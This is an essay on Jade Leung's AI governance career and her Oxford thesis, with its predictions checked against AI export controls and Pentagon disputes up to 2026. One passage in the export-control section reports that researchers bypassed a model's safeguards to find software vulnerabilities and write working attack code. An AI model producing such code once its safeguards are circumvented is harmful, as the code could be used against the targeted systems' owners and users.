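# Jade Leung's AI governance work before government: GovAI, the Oxford thesis and OpenAI

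## Founding and running the Centre for the Governance of AI

Jade Leung is a researcher and policy adviser in AI governance, the field that deals with the rules, institutions and norms shaping how people build and use artificial intelligence. From 2018 to 2020 Leung helped set up and run the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then a research group at the University of Oxford, and during those years finished a doctoral thesis on who would control the technology. Leung became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, the government's research body on risks from advanced AI, in October 2023, and the Prime Minister's AI adviser in 2025. Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair of the institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Downing Street was still looking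 for a new adviser on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relied on a report in the Guardian.

Leung studied at Auckland, Cambridge and Oxford, and held a Rhodes scholarship at Oxford. After GovAI, Leung worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, first as an adviser on governance and policy and then, from June 2022, as governance lead. The June 2022 date comes from BusinessCloud, a British business news site, which also reports that Leung was at GovAI from 2017 to 2020. GovAI's own records support 2020 as the end date but not 2017 as the start date.

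### A field in its infancy

When Leung entered AI governance, the field had few people and no settled boundaries. She distinguished it from technical AI safety in *On the Governance of AI with Jade Leung* (2019), a long podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Safety researchers ask how to build advanced systems well, and she described governance as "broadly everything else that's not that", meaning the social, political and economic setting in which people develop and use the technology.

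Leung was keen to separate governance from government. Laws can steer AI, but so can a laboratory's publication policy, a newspaper story, a funder's choice of project or an engineer's choice of employer. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a set of slides from 2019, Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded GovAI, distinguished two senses of "governance". The descriptive sense covers the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, and the normative sense means a good set of such processes, usually ones that are effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. Much of the early research was descriptive. Leung thought the field needed to understand better who controlled what before it could recommend much.

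GovAI sorted its questions into four clusters. The technical cluster covered where AI was heading and which inputs (computing power, algorithms or skilled people) held it back. The political cluster covered relations among powerful firms and states. "Ideal governance" covered the institutions that a world with advanced AI ought to have, and "policy" covered how to turn long-term aims into steps that somebody could take now. The output was similarly varied. Jeffrey Ding wrote on China's AI strategy, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled how growing investment shifts the balance between attack and defence, and Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about AI because they thought governance needs public legitimacy.

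GovAI dates its founding to 2018 and names Dafoe as the founder. The founding was mostly a change of name, since GovAI succeeded a Yale research group started in 2016 and Oxford's Governance of AI Program, started in 2017. The centre was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford institute led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In its annual report for 2018, GovAI said the new name was meant to signal growth. It also described Leung and Markus Anderljung as "recent hires" who together filled one and a half project manager posts.

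So Leung cannot literally have started at GovAI in 2017, but may well have had some tie to the Oxford programme before it was renamed. The label "co-founder" also needs qualifying. GovAI says on its profile page, *Jade Leung*, that Leung "helped to co-found and lead" it, but mentions only Dafoe on its history page. Both accounts can be true if Dafoe started the group and Leung helped turn it into a centre. GovAI recorded Leung's departure in its annual report for 2020.

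The centre stayed small, with five full-time researchers in 2018, a core team of seven in 2019 and one of nine in 2020. It relied heavily on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, awarded the Future of Humanity Institute £13.3 million in 2018, and GovAI received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute. When GovAI opened its first fellowship in 2019, more than 250 people applied and it accepted five.

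### Choosing what to study

By mid-2019 Leung was GovAI's Head of Research and Partnerships. The OECD's *Jade Leung*, a short biography from the OpenAI years, describes Leung as the first person to hold that title. The speaker's biography for Leung's TEDx talk, *Why governing artificial intelligence is our opportunity* (2019), mentions a "central role" in steering GovAI's research, priorities and projects. Less is recorded about hiring and partnerships. GovAI hoped in 2018 that its two new project managers would make growth possible, and it brought in Alexis Carlier as a project manager after Leung left, so Leung's post probably still included much of the original project management work. Leung also spoke for the group at events in London, San Francisco and Paris.

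In *Jade Leung*, a Future of Life Institute profile for readers considering the field, Leung mostly describes how new everything was. Leung enjoyed arriving in the "earliest days" of the field's growth, but disliked constantly feeling that time was running out. Leung advised newcomers, particularly women, to assume they had something to contribute and then contact people already doing the work.

Leung also described on the podcast how she set research priorities. She wanted to be able to explain how a piece of research would change a decision, and worked backwards from there. The first step was to identify who would be making important decisions in the near to medium term. Some of these people build AI in firms and laboratories, and others shape the conditions under which the builders work, through law, markets or research culture. The next step was to pick a decision. If a firm's aims look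 wrong, research might help to shift them. If only its tactics are poor, research might show that it should, for example, coordinate more with others or think harder about what it publishes.

Leung immediately saw a flaw in this test. Applied strictly, it would rule out a study of which inputs drive AI progress and who controls them, because such a study serves no particular decision. Much of GovAI's work was of that kind, so the test can only have been one consideration among several.

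Leung was also impatient with dividing AI problems into short-term and long-term, and preferred to ask how high the stakes were and whether they would rise as AI became more capable. Automation was one example, since job losses that are manageable now could become a transformation of the whole labour market. Privacy was another, because norms tend to stick, and those that societies accept for narrow systems are likely to remain when the systems are powerful.

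GovAI avoided lobbying because of the same belief in stickiness. Institutions are slow to build and hard to remove, and Leung did not think the group was confident enough in its views to press them on governments. Leung admitted that the drawback of this caution was that governance would happen whether or not careful people took part. Leung also suspected that researchers in the field favoured private AI labs over governments partly because the people in the labs were more like themselves.

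### The Windfall Clause

One project proposed a policy called the Windfall Clause, a voluntary promise by an AI developer to share its profits with the world if they ever become enormous. The firm signs before anyone knows whether it will build advanced AI, and agrees in advance on how the money would be distributed. It owes nothing unless its profits cross a threshold set too high for any ordinary success to reach.

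Dafoe's slides give "a trillion dollars annually" as an illustrative threshold, with all profits above it going to humanity at large. A signatory that made $900 billion in a year would pay nothing, while one that made $1.4 trillion would owe $400 billion, or about $50 for each of the world's eight billion people. At $9 trillion, it would owe $8 trillion, or $1,000 per person. The clause would therefore have very little effect until one company's profits were on the scale of a large national economy, which is the case its designers had in mind. In later summaries, GovAI referred less specifically to "a substantial part of profits", so the amount owed would depend on the schedule that a firm had signed.

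Leung said the money could reduce inequalities caused by AI development or support people who had lost their work. It could also pay for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals or something like a universal basic income.

A firm that makes the promise before the race is decided gives up only a small chance of future money, which is why Dafoe's slides call adoption "substantially costless". One objection is that keeping the promise can cost a fortune, and by the time it falls due the firm may be rich enough to fight it in any court, or the world may have changed so much that the terms no longer make sense.

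Cullen O'Keefe, the proposal's first author, addressed the general form of this problem in a separate 2019 GovAI report, *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*. O'Keefe accepted that the upheaval of a transition to advanced AI could leave an earlier agreement useless or even harmful, and proposed tools from legal theory for writing agreements that allow for upheaval. Leung gave a more political answer when the interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked how anyone could change the incentives of a profit-maximising company. Leung called this one of the hardest parts of the argument, and pointed to the threat of regulation, to consumers and above all to employees, whom AI firms need. Leung added that relying on well-meaning founders was "not a very robust strategy".

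These replies explain why a firm would sign better than they explain why it would pay. Legal drafting helps only while courts can enforce the result, and a company with trillions in profit and highly capable AI would need its employees less than any company does today. The clause seems most useful for establishing early that such profits carry obligations, and Leung presented it in a similar spirit, as the start of a conversation. GovAI credits the project with inspiring the Shared Prosperity Initiative at the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil society groups.

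The paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2020 conference on AI, ethics and society. Leung is listed fifth of six authors, after O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Carrick Flynn and Garfinkel and before Dafoe. Dafoe's earlier slides credit the other five but not Leung, which suggests that Leung joined late or played a supporting role.

### What Washington could do

The review of policy levers was closer to Leung's own interests. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Leung, O'Keefe and Dafoe had begun it by 2019. They asked how the US government can influence AI companies and how the companies can influence the government. They also asked how each side would use its levers as AI developed, and how the US levers compare with those in other countries.

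In the podcast, Leung named some of the government's tools, such as seizing patents, controlling research publications, restricting exports and limiting investment. In 2019 the private sector seemed to be leading AI, with governments trailing behind, but the inventory was drawn up because Leung expected states to become much more involved before long. Leung based that expectation on the thesis, which studied how control over earlier technologies had shifted between the American state, firms and researchers.

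In 2019, Leung, Dafoe and Fischer analysed one policy tool, export controls, in *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine on defence and security. The US Department of Commerce had announced that it was considering controls on a group of emerging technologies, several of them relevant to AI. Such controls work at the national border. They had worked fairly well on weapons and other physical goods, but less and less well on cryptography, which is largely software. Leung expected the same problem with AI, and also worried about a world of rival economic blocs, each guarding its own technology. The three concluded that export controls are at best a niche tool for a technology like AI, and a poor one if used carelessly.

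In related papers, Nathan Calvin and Leung examined how companies and governments handle intellectual property in AI, and O'Keefe looked at how national security concerns had affected past American antitrust decisions. This work described what Washington was able to do rather than recommending what it should do. That is a more modest contribution, but its usefulness does not depend on getting the right policy the first time.

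### After Oxford

GovAI left Oxford the year after Leung did. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had offered Dafoe a senior role, but Oxford would not let him hold both posts. The centre's status at the university depended on his doing so, so GovAI announced that it would become an independent non-profit.

On the effective altruism movement's discussion forum, a reader of the announcement asked how having a DeepMind employee as co-leader would affect GovAI's research, since its agenda included the legal tools a state could use to control AI companies. GovAI answered that it would continue to study regulation, that people with a clear conflict of interest would step aside from the relevant decision, and that it was aiming for a board on which none of industry, policy or academia had a majority. When GovAI relaunched, Garfinkel ran it as acting director, Dafoe advised it as president and Leung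 stayed on as an affiliate.

By November 2026, GovAI had about sixty people under Garfinkel, now its executive director, according to its *Team* page. The page still lists Leung and Dafoe as affiliates. GovAI is an American non-profit with a British subsidiary, and it runs a fellowship in Washington.

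## The thesis's model and its test on three earlier technologies

In the doctoral thesis *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, submitted in international relations in July 2019, Leung argued that certain powerful technologies go through much the same political struggle, so the history of older ones can help predict who will control AI. The international relations scholar Duncan Snidal supervised the thesis. Its examiners were the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Allan Dafoe, who had also helped refine its central concept.

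Scholars had argued since the early 1970s about whether multinational companies were taking power from governments. Raymond Vernon warned in 1971 that national sovereignty was "at bay", then found ten years later that governments were better informed and better equipped than ever. Leung thought that a contest between "the state" and "the market" was too crude a picture, and preferred to study where the interests of particular actors align or conflict. Leung also included researchers, whom international relations scholars had mostly ignored, because skilled people are often a scarce input in a high-technology industry.

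### Which technologies count

Leung calls the class "strategic general purpose technologies". A technology belongs to it only if it has great economic value and its developers can capture that value. Roads also make a country richer, but the gains go mostly to people other than the builders, so private firms have little reason to build them unprompted.

The technology must also matter to national security, by changing what armed forces can do or by creating a risk of serious harm. Either one is enough. The harm might come from deliberate misuse, from accidents, or from slower changes such as a less stable balance between rival states.

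Finally, it must be general purpose, as economists use the term for electricity and computers. Such technologies are useful in many sectors and lead to further inventions for decades. They are usually also "dual-use", meaning that they have both civilian and military uses.

Each property brings in one of the model's three actors. Profit attracts firms, security attracts the state, and the long series of further inventions keeps researchers involved. The drawback is that part of the pattern then follows from how the class of technologies is defined. A technology that interested no government could not have counted against the model, because it would have fallen outside the class.

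### How the model works

The state, meaning the national government, wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's risks. Firms want profit. Researchers, whom Leung defines as people in academic and non-profit institutions, want to do research, out of some mixture of ambition, money and curiosity. Leung holds these goals fixed and tracks four things that help or hinder the actors in pursuing them:

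- Research funding comes mainly from the state at first, because governments can tolerate more risk, and then from firms once profits look likely. Researchers depend on somebody else's money throughout, and only the strings attached to it change.
- Innovation capacity is the ability to push the technology forward. It starts with researchers and some government laboratories, and gathers in firms as the work turns from discovery to products.
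- Legislation is a tool that only the state has. The state can use it more easily as the technology matures, since there are now specific products and companies to write rules about, and it weighs more and more on firms and researchers.
- Public concern increasingly constrains governments, which answer to voters, and firms, which need customers and staff. Researchers can turn it to their advantage by speaking for the public.

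These shifts happen in three phases. In "emergence and promise", researchers make the basic discoveries, mostly with public money. In "commercialisation and proliferation", the first companies, patents and private investors appear. Supply chains and research communities spread across borders, armed forces start to take the technology seriously, and people begin to worry about misuse. In "consolidation and contestation", a few firms dominate the market and clash more seriously with the state. A sudden event, such as a well-publicised accident or attack, typically starts this last phase by frightening the public and giving regulators an opportunity to act.

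The predictions concern synergies and conflicts between pairs of actors. Two actors have a synergy when their goals align and each has something the other lacks. They have a conflict when their goals are opposed and at least one can hinder the other. Leung expects three synergies: the state increasingly depends on firms for the best technology, state support for research becomes less important over time, and firms' support for research becomes more important.

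The model also includes four conflicts, all of which Leung expects to intensify. The state tries to stop firms from spreading the technology abroad and researchers from spreading knowledge and skills. The public turns against firms that sell to the state for military or security purposes, and researchers clash with firms over ethics. One consequence is that the state becomes more dependent on firms while also becoming more determined to restrain them.

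### Choosing the cases

Leung chose cases by rating seven technologies on the three defining properties. Leung studied biotechnology and cryptography, which scored "high" on all three, and aerospace, which scored "high" on economic value and security but "moderate" on generality. Leung excluded nuclear technology because it has few uses, and microprocessors because they scored "low" on security relevance. Laser technology scored no higher than "moderate" on any property, and the economic and security importance of nanotechnology was still unclear.

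All three case studies are set in the United States, which led many of these industries for much of the twentieth century and where they had time to mature. Leung's analysis was qualitative and drew on laws, presidential directives, speeches, company reports and other people's histories. For each case, Leung judged whether each resource, constraint and relationship had strengthened, weakened, stayed the same or never mattered. The arrows in the thesis's tables record these judgements.

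### Cryptography

Cryptography illustrates the model best, because almost every predicted conflict appeared. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence for the US government, had developed the field in secret. When academics such as Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford began to work on it publicly in the 1970s, the NSA tried to restrain them. According to Leung, it privately pressed researchers to withdraw papers and sought limits on National Science Foundation grants for cryptography. It also asked researchers to submit papers for review before publication, and they complied, though the scheme was voluntary. The government also used the Invention Secrecy Act to seize patents related to security.

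The NSA soon accepted that it could not stop publication, and by the 1980s it had turned its attention to products. By then much of the innovation came from companies such as IBM, and some researchers had started their own firms. The NSA set up programmes to obtain commercial encryption for government use while trying to block exports of strong encryption. It also lobbied covertly for weaker technical standards. The agency was both courting the industry and restraining it, which is the double movement the model describes.

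The fight over exports peaked in the 1990s. Vendors wanted foreign customers, while the government feared that foreign adversaries would use encryption to hide their messages. Researchers mostly sided with the vendors, and they became champions of free speech and privacy through *Bernstein v. United States*, a case about the right to publish encryption code. The firms won, and the government relaxed its export controls. Leung reads this change of strategy as an implicit admission that the government could not contain a technology with a global market and freely available code.

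A calmer period followed, in which officials and companies both wanted strong encryption to protect against hackers and foreign spies. In 2003 the government approved a public encryption standard for classified information. The NSA also paid the company Certicom $25 million to license its patents.

The calm ended in 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the agency had been tapping companies' systems, often without their knowledge. The government had reportedly threatened Yahoo with a fine of $250,000 a day if it refused to join one data-collection programme. Apple, Google and others responded to the leaks by strengthening their encryption. In 2016 the FBI sought a court order to make Apple help unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple refused, and more than 40 technology companies filed briefs in its support.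 Leung counts this round as another win for the firms. The win was partial, because the FBI found another way into the phone and the courts never settled whether Apple had to help.

Meanwhile, many companies were cooperating quietly. Leung cites a Reuters report that the NSA had agreed to pay the security company RSA $10 million to make a weak random number generator the default in its products, and a 2010 survey that found 1,931 private companies working on intelligence projects. The original model did not account for the fact that famous consumer brands could lose customers by helping the NSA, while obscure suppliers mostly did not face that risk.

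### Aerospace and biotechnology

Aerospace had one large fight of the predicted kind, over satellites. American companies wanted to launch satellites on Chinese rockets, and by 1996 they had won looser export rules. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite exploded, and two American firms, Loral and Hughes, shared findings about the cause with their Chinese counterparts. Critics said this could help China build better missiles. In 1998 Congress reclassified commercial satellites as munitions, and the new rules delayed shipments of even harmless parts such as screws. Loral eventually paid $20 million to settle and Hughes paid $32 million, though investigators had found no conclusive proof against them. American firms' share of the world market for satellite components fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999. Leung blames the export rules, but most of that period came before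 the 1998 law.

In biotechnology, researchers acted first. After scientists learned to recombine DNA from different organisms, they agreed to pause the riskiest work and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to write safety guidelines. They hoped to persuade Congress that legislation was unnecessary. Members introduced sixteen bills in 1978, but Congress passed none, partly because researchers lobbied against them and retracted some of their own earlier warnings.

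The state became much stricter after somebody posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001. New laws restricted visas for foreign researchers and treated sharing some knowledge with them as an export. The government later limited funding for experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. Researchers also clashed with firms over patents, notably when the company Celera set out to sequence the human genome privately and sell early access to the data.

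### How well the model fitted

The results below come from Leung's summary table, which compares the seven predicted relationships with the three histories. "Absent" means that Leung judged the relationship irrelevant to that case.

| Relationship | Predicted | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State depends on firms' technology | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
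| State supports research | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Firms support research | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| State tries to stop firms spreading technology | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| State tries to stop researchers spreading knowledge | Stronger | Absent | Stronger | Stronger |
| Public backlash against firms selling to the state | Stronger | Absent | Absent | Stronger |
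| Researchers clash with firms over ethics | Stronger | Absent | Stronger | Absent |

Sixteen of the model's 21 predictions are correct, including all nine about synergies and seven of the twelve about conflicts. Of the five incorrect predictions, four involve public backlash or ethical clashes between researchers and firms, and three are about aerospace.

A companion table covers the actors' goals, resources and constraints, and 37 of its 51 entries match. Public concern has the lowest match rate, at four of nine, and Leung accepts that the evidence on it was inconclusive. The model therefore accounts for money and security much better than for conscience and public opinion.

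Leung added three contextual factors to explain the model's wrong predictions. The most general is whether a technology was defense-first, like aerospace, or civilian-first, like biotechnology. The state pursues military and security aims from the start with a defense-first technology, and economic growth comes later or hardly features. When a technology is civilian-first, growth is the initial aim, and security becomes a priority only once people see a threat. In biotechnology, an early treaty against biological weapons also discouraged military interest for decades.

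Another factor is how much the industry depends on the state as a customer. Aerospace companies rely largely on government contracts, and Leung includes newcomers such as SpaceX in this. The public already sees these companies as part of the national effort, so a new military contract causes little outrage. Aerospace researchers also mostly identified with the agency or company that employed them, so there was hardly any independent community to oppose either.

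The remaining factor is that the public and researchers criticise some firms more than others. Apple has a reputation with millions of customers to protect. A company that runs network infrastructure, or makes vaccines for a biodefence programme, can work for the government without most people hearing of it.

### Weaknesses of the test

Leung says the model began with existing literature and "general intuition", and that the case studies then prompted "further iterations and refinements". The same three histories therefore helped shape the model and later served as the evidence for it. A score of 16 out of 21 would be impressive if the predictions had been written down before the cases were studied. Here it mainly shows that one fairly simple scheme can describe three complicated histories reasonably well, which is useful but not a test in the usual sense.

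The same problem is worse for the contextual factors, because Leung introduced them to explain particular misses. The state is the main customer in only one of the three cases, aerospace, so that factor was bound to fit it. Leung's discussion attributes the lack of backlash against aerospace firms to their dependence on government customers, while the summary table attributes it to their defence origins. One miss falls outside all three factors. Cryptography researchers did not clash with firms, because the two groups were mostly on the same side against the state. Leung concedes that the cases offer too little evidence to test what difference a technology's origins make.

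Some of the matches also look generous. The satellite dispute peaked in the second phase of the aerospace story, and Leung calls it the one exception to a cooperative relationship, which fits poorly with a conflict that keeps strengthening. Large telecommunications companies spent more on space research in 1959 than NASA did, so private money did not simply replace public money as the technology matured. In cryptography, the NSA put heavy pressure on researchers at first but largely left them alone by the 1980s, although the *Bernstein* case later revived the conflict. Counting these three as misses would reduce the score to 13.

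Three cases from one country are also a small sample, and they are not really independent. Leung starts a new phase in 2001 in all three. The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed made the American government more willing to restrict almost anything with a security angle, so a turn towards control that looks like a stage in a technology's development could partly reflect events in the United States. Leung also did not study any technology outside the class for comparison. Private money probably overtakes public money in many industries that grow out of laboratories, whether or not they are strategically important.

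Leung left microprocessors out of the study because of their "low" security relevance, an awkward omission given that advanced chips later became the main target of American export controls on AI. A "moderate" rating would have tied microprocessors with aerospace, and a "high" would have put them ahead of it. Chips would also have been an instructive case because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, whereas anybody can copy encryption software.

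Even where the model fits, it describes how hard the actors push, not who wins. In both the satellite and the encryption disputes, the state tried to stop firms from selling a sensitive technology abroad. Both have the same arrow in the table, but the state won the satellite dispute and lost the one over encryption. An official who wanted to know whether export controls on AI would work, not just whether somebody would try them, would have to look beyond the model.

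## The thesis's predictions for AI, checked against events to 2026

Leung classes AI as a civilian-first technology. It began as an academic project at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956, and the US government at first wanted it mainly for economic growth. Military use became a central aim only in 2014, with a new Pentagon strategy for staying ahead of rivals. The label fits loosely, because the Pentagon's research agency paid for much of the early work at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, mostly without conditions. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Defense Department also pushed AI laboratories towards military projects.

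Leung dates the end of AI's first phase, which included two false starts, to 2012. The second phase, commercialisation and proliferation, began in 2013 and was still under way in 2019. Private funding had overtaken public funding by then. Amazon spent $16.1 billion on research and development of all kinds in 2017, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13.9 billion, while the federal budget for 2019 included $5.3 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems. The predictions therefore concern a technology approaching the third phase, consolidation and contestation.

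Leung expected AI to follow roughly the same course as earlier technologies. She disagreed with two views held by many commentators in 2019, that AI firms were too big to regulate and that their researchers had become a political force.

### Export controls

Leung expected the state to treat AI increasingly as a national security issue, and to use export controls in particular to keep the technology, and the knowledge and people behind it, from adversaries. Export controls were prominent in the three historical cases. Leung also expected them to work poorly on software, as they had on encryption, and to anger companies and scientists.

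On 19 November 2018, eight months before Leung submitted the thesis, the US Commerce Department announced a review of emerging technologies. *To maintain tech edge, US seeks export controls on AI* (Atherton, 2018) describes the review, and Leung cites the review as a first step towards the controls she predicted. Anyone following the trade press could have guessed that the government would try such controls, so her prediction about how well they would work is the more useful part of the forecast.

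A month after Leung submitted the thesis, *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) set out when export controls succeed. The country imposing them needs enough of the market that buyers cannot simply go elsewhere. The United States had a clear monopoly over few components of AI, so it would usually need its allies to adopt matching rules, and they were less worried about China than it was. The product must also be hard to move, which most software is not.

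Leung and colleagues found one notable exception in the equipment and expertise for designing and making AI chips, where a few democracies still had an edge. Controls on people looked much worse. More than half of the top AI talent working in the United States was foreign, and the largest group came from China, so driving these people out could strengthen the countries the controls were meant to hold back. They preferred better science education, faster visas for skilled workers and close cooperation with allies.

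The 2018 review led to little at first. The Commerce Department did not follow it with matching controls on AI, according to Abdelhady's *Federal AI Panel May Guide New Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, and attention moved to hardware. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, also singled out chipmaking equipment as the place where controls were likely to work, in its *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*.

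In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It acted alone at first, but the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of that equipment, introduced their own limits in 2023. These controls are close to the exception that Leung and colleagues had identified, including the need for allies. The article was a better guide here than the thesis, which had left microprocessors out of its cases.

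The effect of the chip controls is hard to judge because nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with all the chips they wanted. A US congressional commission on China concluded in March 2026 that these developers were innovating "close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints", as The News reported in *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, but their progress does not show that the controls failed. Washington had also loosened the controls in December 2025 by approving exports of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip.

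Controls on the models themselves came later and did not last. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule covering model weights, the numbers learned in training that a computer needs to run a model. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

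A year later the same administration went further than the rule had. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Mythos 5 for a few trusted cybersecurity partners and Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, for the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models.

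The order stretched existing law. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under export control when the department acted as though it already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued.

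The episode shows a gap in Leung's reasoning about software. Encryption code was hard to control in the 1990s because anyone who had a copy could pass it on. Fable 5's customers had no copy to pass on, because they used the model over the internet while it ran on computers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners. One letter was therefore enough to end access worldwide in an evening.

The cut-off's benefit to security is less clear. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and produce working attack code for one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every other model the company tested could produce the same attack code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, the order took a product away from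 foreign customers without denying much to an adversary, which is the problem of market leverage that Leung and colleagues had described.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Secretary kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. OpenAI had also limited the release of its new model at the government's request. The power to control exports therefore proved useful for bargaining with American firms, whether or not it helped stop proliferation.

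Leung's doubts look well founded for models that anybody can download. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American companies were adopting such models from China because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Congress had once funded a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese telecoms equipment from American networks, but a model is harder to trace than that equipment because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

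The committees also described how developers copy the capabilities of models they cannot download. Federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs for this purpose. A ban on exporting weights would not prevent this, which gives the government a reason to control who uses a model. In 2026 Zhipu, a Chinese developer already subject to American trade restrictions, released a downloadable model that an American developer judged comparable to Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

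The first prediction came true, and its warning about software did in part. The state acted mostly through powers it already had. Members of Congress had proposed several laws for frontier AI models, but none had passed by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### Which firms work with the military

Leung's second prediction was that AI firms would split over whether to work with the state on defence. Her argument starts from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme set up in 2017 to bring machine learning into military work, beginning with the analysis of drone video. In March 2018 the press revealed that Google was a contractor. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work and about a dozen resigned. In June Google decided not to renew the contract, and days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October it withdrew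 from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

Leung thought that firms with less public exposure would take Pentagon AI work even if a few famous ones turned it down, while many observers concluded that Silicon Valley would keep refusing. BAE Systems, Booz Allen Hamilton, Cisco and Raytheon all had Pentagon AI contracts, with Booz Allen's worth $886 million. Anduril, a young defence company, had begun working on Maven, and Leung thought it was plausibly filling the role intended for Google.

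Most of these were traditional defence contractors, and nobody doubted that they would sell to the military. The thesis also contains evidence against dividing companies by visibility. Amazon and Microsoft are as visible as Google, and Leung records that both kept government contracts in 2018 despite staff protests.

The best-known AI firms have since moved closer to the Pentagon. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its AI principles. That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

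Anthropic later quarrelled with the Pentagon over the terms of its work. The company had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this chronology, drawing on the appeals court's opinion.

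The courts disagreed about whether the government could do this. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer recounts in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk.

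On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The company argued that the ruling conflicts with the Californian ruling and gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

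The prediction was partly right. Firms did split, but visibility does not explain the position each one took. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all well known to the public, and all three sold to the military. They differed in which conditions they insisted on and how much they would risk to keep them. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon in the same week that Anthropic refused, and said the agreement preserved similar limits.

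Leung foresaw that AI firms would come under more pressure to serve national defence. But the thesis presents cooperation mainly as the firm's choice, one that might offend the public and its own staff. In 2026 the greatest danger for a firm that set limits came from its defence customer. Some firms' willingness to cooperate was already in the news by 2018, so predicting it may not have required the thesis's model. The distinction between visible and obscure firms, which Leung drew from historical cases, has held up worst.

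### What became of researchers' influence

Leung's third prediction was that AI researchers would lose influence, though in 2019 they seemed to be gaining it. Besides Maven, Google's Project Dragonfly, a planned censored search engine for China, had reportedly all but ended in December 2018 after objections from the company's privacy team. Leung suspected both cases were anomalies. She expected the supply of skilled people, who were scarce at the time, to grow. She also expected researchers to depend more on companies for money, and national security law to restrict whom they could work with and what they could share.

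Leung had counterexamples from the same year, when Amazon and Microsoft did not give way to their employees. Amazon's employees had asked it to stop selling facial recognition software to the government. Microsoft's had asked it to stop working with the immigration enforcement agency and to stay out of the Pentagon cloud contract that Google had abandoned.

In the thesis, "researchers" means academics and non-profit staff, but nearly all of the evidence concerns employees of large companies, many of whom do no research. The two groups' influence could easily change in opposite directions, because a shift of money and computing power to industry reduces professors' influence but can give engineers in industry more power over employers who cannot do without them.

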